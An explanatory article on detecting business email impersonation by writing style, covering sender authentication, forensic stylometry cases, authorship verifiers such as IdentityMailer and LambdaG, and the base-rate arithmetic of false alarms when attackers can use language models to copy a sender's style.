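# Detecting impersonation by writing style when attackers and defenders both use language models

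## Email impersonation and the idea of checking a sender's style

Email impersonation is sending a message under another person's name. Its main commercial form is business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague, an executive or a supplier, usually to redirect a payment. Most defences examine how a message travelled, which address it came from, or what links and files it carries. A smaller group examines the prose, using software that learns how a person usually writes and flags messages that differ. This technique is based on stylometry, which measures writing habits such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length to identify who wrote a text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let an attacker copy another person's style with little effort, and they also give defenders better tools for comparing texts.

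Business email compromise cost victims a reported $3.05 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The losses were spread over 24,768 complaints, an average of about $123,000 each. Total losses were a tenth higher than in 2024, but they had already reached $2.95 billion in 2023, so the figures show no sudden jump attributable to better language models.

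Only 135 of the complaints from 2025 mention AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. This is weak evidence that criminals rarely use AI, because the FBI applies its AI label when a complaint refers to AI, and people who receive a fluent email can seldom tell what produced it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams also do not realise how far AI was involved.

Two of the FBI's cases show how the crime usually works. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri, about to close on a property, received an email from the supposed title company (the firm that handles the transfer of ownership) with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The following month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bureau had already arranged a freeze on the account, so the receiving bank queried the second transfer and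 the sending bank issued a recall. In the FBI's description, the fraud was detected from the account number, and the wording of the emails played no part.

### Three ways to appear as someone else

An attacker can impersonate a company's chief executive by falsifying the sender's address, because the basic mail protocol lets anyone write any address in an email's "From" line. The attacker can also register a lookalike domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) that differs from the real one by a letter or an added word.

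An easier method is to open or borrow an ordinary mailbox with no connection to the company and set its display name to the executive's. Many mail programs, especially on phones, show the name prominently and hide the address.

The most dangerous method is account takeover, in which the attacker gets into the executive's real mailbox, for example with a stolen password, and sends emails from it.

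Sender authentication, the usual technical defence, consists of three linked standards. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the machine delivering a message is on the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key that the domain owner publishes. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way. Neither standard by itself protects the address that the reader sees, because SPF checks a separate return address and a DKIM signature may belong to any domain. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets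 the owner state whether receivers should deliver messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or refuse them.

A pass therefore proves that a server authorized by the domain sent the message, but it is no evidence of who wrote it. A forged address fails, and the receiver can refuse the message if the real domain has a strict DMARC policy. A lookalike address passes because the attacker owns the lookalike domain and can publish valid records for it. A stranger's account also passes, because its provider did send the message and none of the three standards checks the display name. In an account takeover, every message passes because the company's own server sends it and signs it with the company's key, as it would for the real executive.

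When an attacker uses a lookalike domain or an unrelated account, the address is still a clue. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used both. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, the company detected more than a million emails, 87.7% of them to users in the United States, which the attacker had sent through accounts at several outside email services. In each email, the attacker used a senior executive's name in the display name, reply-to name and signature, and asked the accounts payable department of that executive's company to pay nearly $50,000 by ACH, the American system for transfers between banks. Below the signature were a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow, followed by a short exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared to discuss the purchase. The president's address used a lookalike domain that the attacker had registered on 31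 July.

Microsoft found signs of generative AI in the template, including wordy code comments and very uniform construction, but cautions that these do not establish how much of the content AI wrote. The emails also had flaws: display names did not match sending addresses, the "forwarded" messages lacked the header lines that real forwarding adds, and at least one subject line misspelt "payment".

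The campaign almost certainly did not copy any individual's style. Microsoft does not say this, but it can be inferred because the story and the invoice identifiers stayed largely the same from target to target while the names of companies and executives changed. A single template cannot match the writing habits of every executive it impersonates. The covering note did little more than approve the invoice and offer a PDF. A style check might have flagged some of these notes, since a company has plenty of its own chief executive's mail to compare them with. But a rule that compares the sender's name with the email address would flag them on firmer evidence, without a model of how anyone writes.

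Account takeover removes that shortcut, and it often meets weaker defences as well. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (Dube, 2025) notes that many organisations trust internal mail by default and never scan it with their email security system. Scanning costs more as volume grows, some organisations see too little benefit to justify the complexity, and some mail infrastructure has no place to insert a scanner. An intruder in one employee's mailbox can therefore write to colleagues almost unobserved. Dube proposes checking whether the account's owner wrote each message, which can work even when the text contains no malware, links or urgent language.

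The case for style checks is strongest for fraud sent from hijacked mailboxes, but nobody knows how much money this fraud costs. The FBI's figure for business email compromise does not separate hijacked mailboxes from fake ones, and its figure for "account takeover" ($359.7 million in 2025) covers fraud by people posing as a bank's support staff. Dube found no research on payment fraud conducted from inside a company's own mail system. He thinks it almost certainly happens, and he attributes the lack of research to victims' privacy and legal worries, which is plausible.

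### The semicolons of Debbie Starbuck

The idea that writing style can expose an impostor who has the right password is older than email filters, and a British murder case shows both its strengths and its limits. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in April 2010 and left the country within a month on a one-way ticket to Amsterdam. He travelled for 31 months, and the NZ Herald reported that he sent her family updates from her email account to make it seem that she was enjoying the trip of a lifetime. This was an account takeover in the terms used here, so sender authentication would not have flagged the emails.

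He also tried to write like her. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount that he had noticed how often Debbie used semicolons and put them into the emails he wrote in her name. (They date the murder to 2012, during a cruise, which conflicts with the press reports.) Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, give the fullest account of what exposed him; Jack Grieve had worked on the case. In emails undoubtedly their own, Jamie used few semicolons and Debbie used many. The disputed emails had far more than even Debbie's did. This made the evidence unclear at first, because a high rate pointed towards her. The linguists then looked at the grammar around each semicolon and found that the semicolons in the disputed emails were placed as Jamie placed his.

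A semicolon can join two complete clauses, separate items in a list, or stand where another writer would put a comma, and most people settle into a pattern without thinking about it. This pattern is much harder to notice than how often someone uses semicolons, even in one's own writing. Starbuck copied his wife Debbie's frequent use of semicolons but overdid it. A crude check for many semicolons would have passed his emails. A check that flagged rates either above or below Debbie's might have caught the excess, but only the placement of the semicolons pointed to him as the writer.

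The linguists also guarded against finding what the police expected them to find. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) report that Grieve did the analysis and saw only a restricted flow of texts, while Grant wrote the expert report. They think such measures reduce confirmation bias but perhaps never remove it. They also distinguish stylistic analysis, which draws its features from the texts of the case, from stylometric analysis, which tends to start from a list designed beforehand. The placement of semicolons is the kind of feature a person finds by reading closely. Software that must handle thousands of senders needs its features, or its method of learning them, ready before the suspicious message arrives.

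An email filter would have a harder task than the linguists in other ways too. The linguists had two candidate authors, undisputed writing by both, a run of disputed emails and time to think. Detectives had other evidence as well, including Debbie's expired passport and transfers from her bank account to her husband's. A filter usually has known writing from only one of the two people, the owner of the mailbox. It may have a single message of three lines, and it has to classify it in seconds. People have done poorly without the advantages the linguists and detectives had. Debbie's family believed the emails were genuine for nearly three years. Zeng and Nini list similar deceptions by text message, in which the killers of Danielle Jones (2001), Jenny Nicholl (2005) and Amanda Birks (2009) wrote from their victims' phones.

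### From a linguist's judgement to a filter

A style check produces a number instead of a linguist's opinion. The software uses a person's past mail to build a sender profile, which is a statistical summary or trained model of how that person usually writes. It then gives each new message a style score, which measures how far the message departs from the profile. The check flags any message that scores above a threshold, which someone has to choose.

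The check can miss an impersonation or flag a genuine message, which is a false alarm. Suppose the owner of a mailbox sends 1,000 messages and an intruder sends 10. If the check flags 9 of the intruder's messages, its detection rate, the share of impersonating messages that it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 20 of the owner's messages, its false alarm rate is 2%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are impersonations, here 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. It depends on the mail, so improving the check does not change it. In most organisations it is far lower than in this example.

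Lowering the distance from a sender's profile at which a message is flagged catches more impostors but also flags more genuine messages. No threshold avoids both errors, because each person's writing varies. The same manager writes curtly on a phone, carefully to a lawyer and chattily to an old colleague, and some of those messages will be further from the profile than a decent imitation is.

To measure these rates, researchers need real email from many people. Companies do not normally publish their email, so most experiments use the Enron corpus. It contains the email of employees at Enron, an American energy company, and became public during the investigations into the company's collapse in 2001. Zeng and Nini describe about 150 users, mostly senior management, and Dube adds that a much smaller group of them wrote most of the messages.

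Cleaning and filtering shrink the usable part further. Zeng and Nini worked with a version of the data stripped of headers, signatures and routine greetings, and kept only the 76 authors with enough text. Dube cleaned messages by hand, removing quoted replies and discarding forwards with no added text. For one prolific sender, 596 message files yielded 369 emails. Cleaning took so much work that he limited his sets of genuine mail to two senders.

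The emails in this corpus come from one company and one professional setting, and people wrote them without AI writing tools. A low false-alarm rate on such mail may not carry over to an office where half the staff use an assistant to polish their drafts. The corpus also lacks labelled examples of impersonation, so experimenters have to create their own, and their results depend heavily on how convincing those imitations are. The emails have been public for two decades, so language models have quite possibly seen them in training, which could make Enron employees easier to imitate than people whose mail has never been public.

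Language models mainly change how well an impostor can imitate the sender. Starbuck had been married to Debbie and had full access to her email account, yet he still got one of her habits only half right. An intruder in a hijacked mailbox today has the owner's sent messages, which are mostly the same material the defender used to build the profile. He can give samples to a language model and tell it in one sentence to write the next message in the same style. Does checking a sender's style still help when copying it is this easy?

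## How a style profile is built and a message scored

Whether a copied style gets past a check depends on what the check measures. Starbuck copied an obvious habit but gave himself away through one he had not noticed. To build a sender profile, software first removes everything from a mailbox except the words its owner wrote, then converts those words into numerical measurements. Designs differ mainly in how the measurements are chosen. A person can choose them in advance, a small neural network can learn them from one sender's mail, or a general program can learn them from the writing of thousands of strangers and apply them to anyone.

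### Cleaning the mail

An email file contains much text that its sender did not write. A reply usually includes the earlier messages, so a profile built from raw files would mix the account owner's habits with those of her correspondents. The mail program also adds the same signature block to every message sent from the account, including an intruder's, so a check that counted the block would make every message look more like the owner's writing.

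Dube did this cleaning by hand. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, automated most of it for the Avocado collection, which holds 64,858 emails from 40 accounts at a defunct technology company. Their program removed greetings, signatures and web links, replaced email addresses with a placeholder and threw out near-duplicates. It also dropped messages shorter than three tokens or longer than 1,000 (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark). The researchers themselves still had to find and exclude the accounts that belonged to machines.

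Thorough cleaning also discards evidence. When Dube looked for the words that best separated one Enron sender's emails from machine-rewritten versions, "Thanks", "Dear", "Sincerely" and "FYI" were among the strongest. Keeping greetings and sign-offs gives a filter more evidence in a three-line message, but these are also the easiest habits for an intruder with access to the Sent folder to copy.

### Hand-chosen features and distance from the norm

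*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) describes IdentityMailer, which checks messages as they leave the sender's account. It measures the frequency of 62 characters and sets of characters, and of 344 function words and phrases, such as "although", "for" and "don't", which hold sentences together but carry little content. It also records 11 kinds of special item, such as dates and phone numbers; 38 formatting habits, such as the type of bullet or the comma before "and" in a list; and 33 summary measures, such as the richness of the vocabulary. For the Enron emails, the researchers added 46 business words, for a total of 534 measurements of writing per message.

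The simplest profile is the average of these measurements over the owner's past messages, known as a centroid. Dube mentions an earlier email defence that stores centroids and flags a message that strays too far from them. Simply adding up the differences from the average would let sentence length dominate the total, because it varies by several words from one message to the next, while the rate of semicolons varies by a fraction of a percent. Dividing each difference by that measurement's standard deviation (its typical spread around the owner's average) puts all the measurements on one scale, but still ignores that some of them rise and fall together.

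The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measurements for the new message and μ the list of the sender's averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each habit varies and how closely each pair of habits varies together. With only two habits the formula becomes simple. If the message is z₁ standard deviations from the norm on one habit and z₂ on the other, and the correlation between the habits is ρ, then:

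D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a manager's longer sentences usually contain more commas, with a correlation of 0.8 between sentence length and commas per sentence. An imitator writes a message in her name in which sentence length is one standard deviation above her average and commas per sentence is one standard deviation below. D² is (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10, which gives a distance of about 3.2. If both measures were one standard deviation above her average, D² would be (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.11 and the distance about 1.1.

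Each habit on its own is equally ordinary in both messages, but the manager often writes long sentences with many commas and hardly ever writes long sentences with few. If her habits follow a bell curve, more than half of her own messages lie further than 1.1 from her average, and fewer than 1 in 100 lie further than 3.2. An imitator who gets each habit nearly right can therefore still stand out by combining them in a way she rarely does.

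The formula needs a lot of mail because, with 534 measurements, the covariance matrix has 142,845 separate entries to estimate. If the mailbox holds no more messages than there are measurements, the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be computed. Designers can drop features, ignore most of the correlations or pull the estimates towards simpler values, but each of these loses some of the information that exposed the imitator in the example.

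IdentityMailer avoids the problem by drawing a boundary instead of measuring a distance. For each user, it gathers that user's messages and an equal number by other people, taken in turn from each colleague and from a pool of outside mail. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, then finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. IdentityMailer classifies a new message by which side of the boundary it falls on.

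Comparing the owner's writing with her colleagues' gives more weight to the habits that distinguish her, which may not be her most frequent ones. An intruder who reads her mail can see her frequent habits but can't easily tell whether the rest of the company shares them. Stringhini and Thonnard rewrote attack emails so that each victim's 20 most common words appeared at the victim's usual rate. The change helped the attack against 50 of 148 users but made it easier to detect for 91.

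The full system also considers when a message is sent and who receives it. It wrongly flagged about 8% of genuine messages for users with 1,000 past emails to learn from, and about 1.7% for users with 8,000. When Stringhini and Thonnard repeated the test using writing habits alone, those rates rose to 22% and 9.8%. They attribute the higher rates to the messages' short length. Earlier research had put the minimum for reliable identification at about 250 words, but 78% of the Enron emails are shorter than that, and half have fewer than 100 words.

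Because of these rates, IdentityMailer holds a flagged message instead of blocking it outright. It asks the sender to confirm her identity, for example with a code sent to her phone, and releases the message if she does.

### One small classifier per sender

Dube's design learns its features during training, whereas people had to choose IdentityMailer's beforehand. It uses a character-level convolutional network, a small neural network that works directly on letters, spaces and punctuation. The network reads up to 1,024 characters of an email and represents each as a list of 16 numbers. It then slides 192 filters along the text, 64 each for spans of seven, five and three characters. Training tunes each filter to some pattern, perhaps a double space after a full stop or a particular abbreviation. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the message. A final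 layer weighs the 192 results and produces a probability that the owner wrote the text, and Dube counts 0.5 or more as genuine.

Because the network keeps only the strongest response, it can detect that a pattern occurs but can barely distinguish one occurrence from twenty. It would largely have missed Starbuck's excess of semicolons, although a filter might have responded to the characters around them.

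The network has 17,665 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training it on 1,108 emails took about 11 minutes on a consumer Apple computer, and scoring 278 emails took under two seconds, so a company could train a separate network for each employee.

Dube tested the design on two randomly chosen Enron senders, with 369 genuine emails from each. He trained on four-fifths of each collection and tested on the rest.

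| Genuine sender | Emails that the sender did not write | Genuine emails flagged | Other emails missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 369 of the sender's emails, rewritten by GPT-4 | 2 of 62 | 3 of 86 | 96.6% |
| First | 369 emails by 11 other Enron senders | 2 of 62 | 0 of 86 | 98.6% |
| First | Both sets above, plus 279 fraud emails from another source | 3 of 73 | 0 of 205 | 98.9% |
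| Second | The same 1,017 emails | 4 of 73 | 0 of 205 | 98.6% |

Dube counts a genuine email as a "positive", so the "false negatives" in his tables are genuine emails that the network rejected, which are usually called false alarms. (He also gives the accuracy of the second test as 98.9%, but his counts give 98.6%.) The false alarm rates range from 3.2% to 5.5%, but they are very uncertain because the samples are small. For example, 2 errors in 62 emails are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. A simpler classifier based on word counts reached 87% to 95% accuracy. In the last test, it flagged no genuine emails but missed 36 of the 205 others.

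The high accuracy doesn't measure how well the method detects imitation of a sender's style. Dube told GPT-4 to rewrite the emails in the tone of the New York Times. The results were longer and more formal than the originals, so they were easy to distinguish from the emails of a sender who signs off "Thanks". An attacker would ask for the sender's own tone, and Dube leaves that test to future work.

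The tests with human writers were also easier than real use would be. A random split puts emails by the same 11 colleagues into both the training and test sets, so the network had been trained on emails by the people it had to reject, which would not normally be true of an intruder. Because the network works on raw characters, it may also have learned the names and projects a sender mentions, not just his writing style.

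### Verifiers that work for any pair of texts

A classifier built for one sender needs hundreds of that sender's messages. A general verifier can compare any questioned text with any writing whose author is known, using other people's writing to judge whether the two are unusually similar. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such methods and proposes a new one.

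#### The impostors method

Koppel and Winter proposed the impostors method in 2014. It represents a text by its most frequent runs of four characters and calculates how similar the questioned text is to the known writing. That score means little alone because any two business emails share a lot, so the method also checks whether the known writing is a closer match than texts by other people, the "impostors". It repeats the comparison many times, leaving out a random part of the features each time. If the same person wrote both texts, the known writing should consistently be the closest match. If an imitator copied only a few conspicuous habits, it stops being the closest match whenever the features that capture those habits are left out.

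Zeng and Nini used a variant that ran 25 rounds with 100 impostors and 300 features. They based the score on where the known author ranked among the impostors.

The impostors' texts must be the same kind of writing as the message being tested. Nini and colleagues cite an experiment on chat logs in which accuracy was 92% when the impostors' texts were other chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles. A company is well placed to meet this requirement because it has plenty of mail from its other employees.

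#### LambdaG

Runs of characters reflect subject matter as well as style. For example, "f th" occurs in both "if the" and "grief therapy". LambdaG, introduced by Nini and colleagues, avoids this by first replacing most nouns, verbs and adjectives with part-of-speech labels, while keeping function words and punctuation. "The cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".

From the known author's masked sentences, LambdaG builds a grammar model, a statistical table that gives the probability of each token after up to nine preceding ones. It then builds a set of reference models, each from the same number of sentences drawn at random from other people's writing. The questioned text receives this score:

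λ = Σₜ (1/r) Σᵢ log [P(t | context, author) / P(t | context, reference i)]

The outer sum runs over every token t in the text and the inner sum over the r reference models. Suppose the author's model gives "over" a probability of 0.20 after "the N V", and the reference models all give it 0.05. The ratio is 4, which adds 0.6 to the score in base-10 logarithms. If the next token is half as probable for the author as for other people, it subtracts 0.3. The total is then 0.3, a likelihood ratio of 2, so the passage is twice as probable if the author wrote it as if someone else did. Sequences that everyone uses, such as "of the", add almost nothing. An analyst can colour each word by its contribution to see which words affected the score most, which neither the impostors method nor a neural network readily allows.

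The raw total exaggerates the evidence because it treats each token as independent. Ten repetitions of a single habit with a ratio of 4 would multiply to odds of about a million to one. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100, and one above 3,300, on a scale where 4 means 10,000 to 1. Analysts usually correct for this by calibration. They score many pairs of texts whose authorship is known and fit a curve that turns raw scores into realistic likelihood ratios.

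Barlow and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no such pairs. They multiply the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the masked text, which shrinks the score for repetitive writing. Across 15 collections of text, this beat calibration in about 45% of tests. They argue that an impersonator should be expected to overuse a known habit. In the Starbuck case, each extra semicolon could have raised an uncorrected LambdaG score in favour of Debbie.

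#### LUAR and STAR

LUAR and STAR replace character counts and grammar tables with style embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts by one author lie close together. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, 2023) describes STAR, which was trained on 4.5 million texts by about 73,000 authors, drawn from books, blogs, tweets and Reddit posts. LUAR was trained on Reddit posts and combines several short excerpts from an author into one embedding.

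Both networks are trained contrastively, on batches that contain several texts by each of many authors. After each batch, training adjusts the network so that texts by the same author become more similar to one another relative to the other texts in the batch. Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ideally, STAR would produce a similarity of 1 for every pair of texts by the same author and 0 for every other pair, but Huertas-Tato and colleagues point out that no network can achieve this because a person's style varies from text to text.

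A company can use an existing network of this kind without training anything. It computes embeddings for the owner's past messages, averages them, and compares the average with the embedding of each new message. Checking one claimed sender is easier than picking an author from many candidates. Given eight samples of 512 tokens from each candidate, STAR picked the right author from as many as 1,616 Reddit users at least 80% of the time.

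#### Comparing the verifiers on email

Nini and colleagues, who invented LambdaG, compared it with several other verifiers on Enron mail, using 96 test cases, half of which paired texts by the same person. LambdaG was right in 90.6% of cases, the impostors method in 82.3% and LUAR in 75.0%. LambdaG rejected 6 of the 48 genuine texts and accepted 3 of the 48 written by someone else. With so few cases, each accuracy is uncertain by six to nine percentage points either way. After fine-tuning on ordinary, unmasked text, LUAR did better than LambdaG on film reviews (82.7% against 79.6%) and news articles (81.2% against 70.5%).

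A more serious problem for anyone building a filter is that each Enron "text" combined several emails by the same author. Nini and colleagues joined them to reach a usable length, on average about 760 tokens on one side of the comparison and 880 on the other. Even with that much text, LambdaG would have raised a false alarm on one genuine text in eight.

### Short messages, new topics and changing habits

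A short message contains too few chances for a writer's habits to appear. Suppose someone uses the word "just" once in every 100 words on average. If each word is an independent draw, a genuine 50-word message has a 61% chance of not containing it, so its absence is almost no evidence of impersonation. A genuine 1,000-word report has only about a 1-in-23,000 chance of not containing it.

Better software reduces the handicap of short texts but does not remove it. In *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual test of authorship methods, the best equal error rate was 10.4% on short texts and 4.8% on the longest. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a verifier rejects genuine texts as often as it accepts texts by other people. The strongest chatbots show the same pattern on the much harder task of naming an author with no list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one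 text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words.

Pooling messages makes authors much easier to tell apart. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blog posts. The chance that LUAR would score a pair by the same author above a pair by different authors was 76% with single posts and 96% with five posts pooled. A filter can easily pool the owner's past mail, but it may have only one message from an intruder, who may need no more than that to redirect a payment.

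Topic can cause both false alarms and missed impersonations. A manager who becomes involved in a lawsuit starts using words that are missing from her profile, while an intruder who continues one of her existing conversations easily matches her vocabulary. Nini and colleagues built a test around this problem from posts on two question-and-answer forums, one about statistics and one about academic life. Pairs by the same author came from different forums, and pairs by different authors came from the same one. LambdaG, which does not use content words, classified 87.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 61.4% for LUAR fine-tuned on the unmasked posts.

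Training on a wide range of authors and subjects encourages embeddings to represent style rather than topic, but doesn't guarantee it. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that it may not be possible to separate the two completely. Separating them matters less for a mail filter than for a court, since a sudden request for money from someone who never handles payments is suspicious in itself. But that suspicion comes from what the message asks for, and a system that reports it as a style mismatch will mislead whoever investigates.

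New employees have sent few emails, so their profiles are less reliable. In Stringhini and Thonnard's tests on real spam, phishing and targeted attack emails, IdentityMailer caught about 80% when the supposed sender had 200 past messages and 90% when there were 1,000 or more. They estimate that a typical office worker sends 33 emails a day, which would add up to 1,000 in about six working weeks. They expect attackers to prefer impersonating senior people with long histories anyway. Assistants sometimes write for senior people, so Stringhini and Thonnard suggest learning a separate profile for each person who regularly uses the account.

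Writing habits also change over the years, though it is unclear how much this affects accuracy. LambdaG's accuracy was 78.2% on academic papers that the same researchers wrote an average of 15.6 years apart, well below its result on Enron. Academic prose also leaves less room for individual habits, so the time gap does not explain the whole difference.

Stringhini and Thonnard expect to update the profile daily or weekly to keep up with drift. They argue that the identity check ensures that only genuine messages enter the profile, but the check applies only to messages that IdentityMailer flags. Other messages enter the profile without confirmation, so an intruder whose first few emails pass will shift the profile towards his own writing and make his next ones less likely to be flagged.

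### A commercial example: Writing Style DNA

Trend Micro, a large security company, has sold a style check called Writing Style DNA. Its 2018 product announcement, *Using Writing Style Checks to Stop CEO Impersonations*, describes the software using the company's own figures. An administrator names the "high-profile users" whom criminals are likely to impersonate, usually the chief executive and directors. The software models each person's style from 300 to 500 sent emails, keeps data about the style but not the text, and can rebuild the model at regular intervals to follow changes. It measures 7,000 elements of style in under a quarter of a second.

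That is at least 14 times as many measurements as emails. A plain Mahalanobis distance can't be calculated from so few emails, so the software must either greatly simplify the calculation or use data from other people's writing. The announcement doesn't specify which.

The style check runs only when a message arrives from outside the company under a name similar to a high-profile user's and has passed the other fraud checks. If the style does not match, the recipient sees a warning to confirm the request by phone or through an address in the company directory. Trend Micro claims that over several months of internal use, the software caught 15 attacks impersonating its chief executive, Eva Chen, that its other checks had missed, and produced no false positives. More than 60 outside customers also tried it, and it caught another 15 attacks at seven of them.

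The claim of no false positives means little without the number of genuine messages the software examined. That number was probably small, because executives seldom write to their own staff from outside addresses. When they do, they mostly use personal accounts, as many of the trial customers discovered, and an administrator can put those accounts on an approved list. IdentityMailer, by contrast, has to check every message a person sends.

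The restriction keeps warnings rare, but it limits the check to emails whose sender address is already a clue. An email from the chief executive's own hijacked mailbox is internal mail, so it would not trigger the process the announcement describes. Trend Micro still offers Writing Style DNA as an additional layer of protection against business email compromise, according to its current documentation, but not to customers on the Standard licence.

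## False alarms when real attacks are rare

Nearly all of a company's mail is genuine, so a style check that wrongly flags even 1 genuine message in 100 produces many more false alarms than there are impostors to find. Whether an alarm is worth investigating therefore depends on the base rate (the share of messages that are impersonations) as well as on the accuracy of the check.

### From error rates to precision

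Precision, the share of flagged messages that are impersonations, follows from Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

Here bd is the share of all messages that are impersonations the check catches, and (1 − b)f is the share that are genuine messages it flags.

Suppose a company handles a million messages, of which 10 are impersonations. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9 of the impersonations and flags about 10,000 genuine messages. Only 9 of the roughly 10,009 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.09%. Better detection hardly helps, since catching all 10 would raise precision only to about 0.1%. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the check could flag no more than 9 genuine messages, a false alarm rate of about 9 in a million.

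Before the check runs, the odds that a given message is an impersonation are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, d/f, which is 90 in this example, raising them to about 1 to 1,100. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000, and the evidence for it would often have to come from an email of fewer than 100 words.

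Ten in a million is a realistic rate for email attacks in general. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) found that fewer than 1 in 50,000 emails (20 in a million) sent to 1,500 customers of the security company Barracuda Networks were attempts at this fraud. The best figures for attacks from hijacked mailboxes come from *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019), which examined 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations and found 1,902 phishing emails from hijacked accounts, or 17 in a million. That probably overstates the general rate, because the study drew a quarter of the organisations from those that had reported such attacks.

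Payment fraud from hijacked mailboxes, the attack that most justifies style checks, looks much rarer. Only 40 of the 1,902 emails contained a fake payment request or a malicious attachment, about 1 in 2.8 million messages sent. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers' detector checked only for malicious links and they relied on users to report other attacks.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. In the published test results he examined, the detectors that looked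 for unusual behaviour, as style checks do, had false alarm rates at least ten times the target of 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson conceded that his scenario fits stolen identities less well, because an impostor may leave many more traces than a quick attack does. Similarly, a style check has dozens of chances to detect an intruder who sends dozens of emails, but perhaps only one to detect an intruder who wants a single payment.

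### Published error rates against the requirement

The table applies the error rates from two studies of style checks to the same million messages with 10 impersonations.

| Check | False alarm rate | Genuine messages flagged | Impersonations caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dube, lowest false alarm rate | 3.2% | 32,000 | 10 | 0.03% |
| Dube, highest false alarm rate | 5.5% | 55,000 | 10 | 0.02% |
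| IdentityMailer, 1,000 past emails | 8.3% | 83,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| IdentityMailer, 8,000 past emails | 1.7% | 17,000 | 9.6 | 0.06% |

The lowest of these false alarm rates is still nearly 2,000 times the required 9 in a million, and IdentityMailer achieves it only by using sending times and recipients as well as writing style. The detection rates are also inflated, because few of the test messages were written to imitate the supposed sender's style.

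Neither study had enough genuine messages to demonstrate a false alarm rate as low as 9 in a million. If a check raises no false alarms on n genuine messages, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For the 62 genuine emails in Dube's smaller tests, that limit is about 5%. Stringhini and Thonnard had 126,075 Enron emails, and raising no false alarms on any of them would only have shown that the rate was below about 24 in a million. Showing that a check meets the requirement would take about 330,000 genuine messages without a false alarm.

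### Why a good ROC curve is not enough

Researchers often summarise a verifier's performance with a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that the verifier scores a random impersonation as more suspicious than a random genuine message. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

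The area under this curve gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below 9 in a million take up less than a hundred-thousandth of the curve's width, so a verifier can do badly at those rates and still have an excellent area.

Suppose that style scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for genuine messages and one for impersonations, far enough apart to give an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. This check catches 83% of impersonations at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 16% at a rate of 9 in a million and 7% at one in a million. A second check catches nine in ten impersonations with no false alarms, but cannot distinguish the tenth from genuine mail. It would be far more useful to a company, even though its area is only 0.95.

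Real mail probably contains more unusual messages than a bell curve predicts. One of the genuine emails that Dube's network rejected contained only a subject line and a web link. People often send emails like this, and if the threshold is meant to flag 9 messages in a million, a handful of them can be enough to reach that number.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Nothing in Bayes' rule says that half of the alarms must be real. If a company can put a price on both kinds of error, it should flag a message whenever the expected loss from delivering it exceeds the expected cost of stopping it. Let M be the cost of a missed impersonation and A the cost of a false alarm. The rule is then to flag a message if:

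likelihood ratio > (A / M) × (1 − b) / b

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable the message's own style score is if an impostor wrote the message than if the owner did.

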